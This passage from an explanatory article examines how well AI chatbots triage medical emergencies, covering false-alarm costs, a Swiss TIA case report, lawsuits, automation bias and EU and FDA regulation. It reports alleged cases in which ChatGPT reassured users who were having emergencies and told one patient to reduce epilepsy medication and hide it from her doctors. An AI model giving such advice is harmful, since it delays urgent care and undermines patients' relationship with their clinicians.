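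A chatbot that misses half of all emergencies could therefore still reduce harm overall if people would make worse decisions without it, while one that misses only a tenth could increase harm if it replaces good judgement or a competent telephone nurse.

People also delay seeking help when no chatbot is involved. *Delay in Seeking Medical Help following Transient Ischemic Attack (TIA) or “Mini-Stroke”* (Mc Sharry, Baxter and colleagues, 2014) reports interviews with 20 patients in England about the reasons for delay. It groups those reasons by whether patients recognised the symptoms, whether anyone was with them, and what kind of care they sought.

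Seeing a doctor doesn't guarantee the right answer either. In *Service factors causing delay in specialist assessment for TIA and minor stroke*, one patient recalled asking her family doctor why her arm and leg kept "stopping". The doctor blamed her shingles and told her to take some tablets. Another doctor sent a patient with visual symptoms to an eye clinic, unaware of the patient's earlier TIA.

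These interviews show how delays happen, but not how often a chatbot's users would have waited without it. The Oxford experiment is still the best evidence on that comparison. It found no clear difference, but it tested 2024 models, so it can't show whether today's chatbots do more good than harm.

Even if a chatbot improves outcomes overall, it helps some people and harms others. Someone who was about to call an ambulance but decided against it because of the chatbot's advice doesn't benefit from it sending other people to hospital.

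### The cost of false alarms

In the same example, 980,000 people have no emergency. If the chatbot sends 10% of them to the emergency department and 80% of those go, they make 78,400 visits. The 21 Kaiser Permanente departments receive about 1.2 million visits a year, or 57,000 each on average. Some of the people the chatbot sends would have gone anyway, but 78,400 visits is more than an average department receives in 16 months.

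The chatbot also sends 14,400 people with emergencies to hospital, so each necessary visit comes with between five and six unnecessary ones. Many people would accept that trade-off, as most of the Dutch family doctors did for chest pain. But the visits may not be spread evenly through the day. About 70% of health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, according to DHInsights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026). At night, the emergency department may be the only place open.

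Even if a man with an aortic dissection has never used a chatbot, an hour's delay caused by the extra visits raises his risk of death as much as the same delay caused by a nurse assigning him the wrong triage level.

False alarms also harm the patients who receive them. They may lose a night's sleep and a day's wages, spend hours worrying that they are about to die, and in some countries receive a large bill. Some have tests that carry risks. After two unnecessary trips to hospital, a person may also be slower to go when the advice is right.

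### A delayed diagnosis in Switzerland

*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man who had repeated spells of double vision after a catheter procedure for an irregular heartbeat. The specialist who performed the procedure told him the symptoms were harmless after-effects, but advised him to see a family doctor or go to the emergency department if they came back.

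When his symptoms came back, the man already suspected a stroke but hoped that ChatGPT would offer a milder explanation and save him the trip. He asked whether visual disturbances were possible after the procedure. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, replied that they were and that they usually went away by themselves, but also told him to inform his doctor. He stayed at home.

About 24 hours later he had a third episode and called an ambulance. Doctors found weakness in the fine movements of his left hand and some loss of feeling there. Both cleared up within an hour of his admission to the stroke unit. Scans showed no new brain damage, and he went home after two days with a diagnosis of TIA and different medication.

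The report's title blames ChatGPT for the delay, but the evidence is more mixed. A doctor had already reassured the man and told him to seek care if the symptoms returned. He ignored that instruction and was looking for a reason to stay at home. ChatGPT's answer seems to have settled his decision. He later described the answer as "valuable, precise and understandable", and the doctor's explanation as partly incomprehensible.

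In the published chat log, the man asked whether his symptoms could be a side effect, and ChatGPT truthfully said yes. When Saenger and colleagues reworded the question as "Could this be a stroke?", ChatGPT said that it could and advised not delaying care. A triage nurse would have noticed that the man should have been asking about a stroke.

### Lawsuits

In July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI over a pulmonary embolism that nearly killed him. The lawsuit claims that GPT-4o advised him to limit his movement and stay at home because of dizzy spells, according to *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), a Reuters report carried by ARY News. When he later mentioned tenderness in his groin, it allegedly told him that this was probably nothing dangerous, and he was in hospital the next day.

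Tenderness in the groin can come from a clot in a deep vein, which may break off and travel to the lungs. The lawsuit makes two separate claims about harm. The reassurance about his groin is a triage error that would have delayed his care by about a day. The advice to keep still is a treatment error, and doctors thought his lack of movement had probably caused the clot.

Winters also alleges that the chatbot at first advised consulting a professional but later stopped doing so. If that is right, a test that scores only the first reply would have missed the problem. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Its spokesperson said that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind a medical outcome is an oversimplification. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that Winters also accuses the company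 of practising medicine without a licence.

The parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026, have also sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her medication without supervision and to hide the change from her doctors (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*). The case is mainly about treatment, but it includes an alleged triage failure. The Israeli news site Ynet's *Don't Tell the Doctor* (2026) reports the parents' claim that the chatbot told her to continue with the plan even after she had seizures. Someone who has a seizure while reducing an epilepsy drug needs help quickly. OpenAI told the press that newer versions are better at recognising urgent situations.

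These claims are allegations by one side in a lawsuit. Even a fully documented case can show only that a certain kind of failure is possible and, if there is a chat log, how it happened. It can't show how common the failure is, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended well. People whom a chatbot persuaded to go to hospital in time have no reason to sue, and few doctors would write a report about them. A single case also can't prove what the patient would have done without the chatbot, as the Swiss report illustrates.

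### Telling the patient when to come back

Safety-netting means telling a patient which changes should make her seek care sooner, so that a wrong decision can still be corrected. Good safety-netting includes a specific sign, a time limit and an action. "Go to the emergency department if you are too breathless to climb the stairs, or if the inhaler hasn't helped within 20 minutes" is much more useful than "see a doctor if you get worse".

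The sign also has to come early enough, and losing the ability to speak in full sentences during an asthma attack comes too late. Some emergencies may have no early sign. The next event after a small brain bleed may be a large one, and after a TIA it may be a stroke, so safety-netting can't make it safe to keep those patients at home.

Whether a missed emergency is caught also depends on the patient. The Swiss man had received clear instructions about what to do if his symptoms came back, but he asked a chatbot instead.

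### Fixed rules

A hospital can protect patients from a bad triage decision by making some steps automatic. In the 2025 study, nurses gave 16.1% of the heart attack patients a middling level of urgency, but this under-triage did not delay their first electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The typical wait for an ECG order was under five minutes whether or not the nurse had chosen the right level. All 21 departments have a rule that lets triage nurses get a rapid ECG for such patients without waiting for a doctor, and Sax and colleagues think this mattered more than the triage level.

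A chatbot could have similar rules, such as always telling anyone with a sudden severe headache to go to hospital, whatever the language model's output. Such a rule is easy to test and gives the same answer every time. But it works only if the patient has the triggering symptom and mentions it.

| Diagnosis | Typical complaint | Patients with that complaint listed first or second |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Chest pain | 78.7% |
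| Aortic dissection | Chest pain | 47.9% |
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage | Headache | 45.8% |

By these figures, also from the 2025 study, a rule triggered only by those complaints would miss about a fifth of the heart attacks and more than half of the dissections and brain bleeds. Adding triggers such as collapse or sudden confusion would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms. Fixed rules are therefore a useful backup for typical emergencies, but patients with unusual symptoms still need a person or system that can use judgement.

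Winters wants the court to order a different kind of rule, one that would make ChatGPT end the conversation when a user needs immediate medical help. This would stop users from talking the chatbot out of good advice, but it could also leave a frightened person without help describing her location to the ambulance service. It also wouldn't prevent the failure he alleges, because the chatbot would end the conversation only if it recognised the emergency.

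### Do clinicians correct the model?

In a hospital, a nurse can reassess a patient who has been waiting, and a doctor will eventually examine her. If a model misses 10% of emergencies, and a nurse and then a doctor each catch half of the missed cases that reach them, 2.5% of emergencies are still missed. This calculation assumes that the checks are independent. A patient with a brain bleed and no headache may mislead the model, the nurse and the doctor in the same way.

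The checks are even less independent if the nurse sees the model's answer first. The tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily is called automation bias, a term used in the title of Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary of recent US guidance on medical software. Suppose a nurse working alone would notice 80% of the emergencies that a model misses, but only 40% after seeing the model's non-urgent rating. Her review would still help, but she would miss three times as many of these emergencies, 60% instead of 20%.

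The Penda Health trial in Nairobi offers some evidence of officers ignoring sound warnings, the opposite of automation bias. Officers ignored 232 red alerts, and at least 150 of these were sound, even if the 232 included every alert the experts had doubts about. The published totals don't show how often officers followed unsafe alerts, which a study of automation bias would need to measure.

A clinician can dismiss an unnecessary alert, but when a model wrongly classifies a patient as non-urgent, no alert prompts anyone to look again. A hospital could reduce this risk by having the nurse record her own triage level before she sees the model's, and by checking how often she then changes hers to a less accurate one.

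### Alone at home

A person at home has almost none of these protections. No nurse is there to recheck her pulse after an hour or notice that she has turned grey. If the chatbot is wrong, the next check is usually her own sense that something isn't right, which its reassurance may have just led her to dismiss. A stroke or low blood sugar can also leave her too confused to recognize that she needs help.

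Another person in the house can help a great deal, since a husband can see his wife's face droop without her typing anything. Mistakes are more dangerous far from a hospital, and DHInsights reports more than 580,000 health messages a week from places over 30 minutes from one.

A chatbot could provide some of the missing protection by asking the user to report back in an hour, or by offering to connect her to a telephone nurse. A follow-up message would at least give the chatbot a second chance to correct a wrong answer. But someone who has become seriously ill may not reply, so the software would need a plan for what to do if she doesn't.

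### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act lists systems for triaging emergency patients among its high-risk uses. Their makers will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). The date is now 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, which can include medical devices (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). The classification depends largely on what the maker intends a system to do, so a hospital triage program clearly belongs in the high-risk group, but a general chatbot may not.

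In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. A 2016 law exempts certain programs that advise health professionals if the professional can review the basis for a recommendation and doesn't rely mainly on the recommendation itself. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026 and, according to the National Law Review, removed most of the language that automatically made software for time-critical decisions a device. But in one example in the new guidance, a program that predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours still counts as a device, while a similar program that estimates longer-term risk can escape regulation (Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026)).

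The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients. FDA's guidance page, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), states that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. This leaves open whether a consumer chatbot is a device, and DHInsights notes that the revision didn't address such chatbots directly.

In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use the kind of AI behind chatbots. The paper would judge risk by how strongly the software directs a user towards an action and how bad the consequences of a wrong output could be. By that standard, telling someone with chest pain to stay at home would be high-risk. But the paper is explicitly neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly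 Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), it doesn't settle which functions count as devices, and formal policy could be months or years away. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the agency had received hundreds of comments by November.

The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product's release if the product were closely monitored afterwards. That could work in a hospital, which can usually find out what happened to its patients. But a chatbot company sees only the conversation. If a user stops replying after the chatbot tells her to rest, she may have recovered, gone to hospital or died, and the company would have to follow up to find out.
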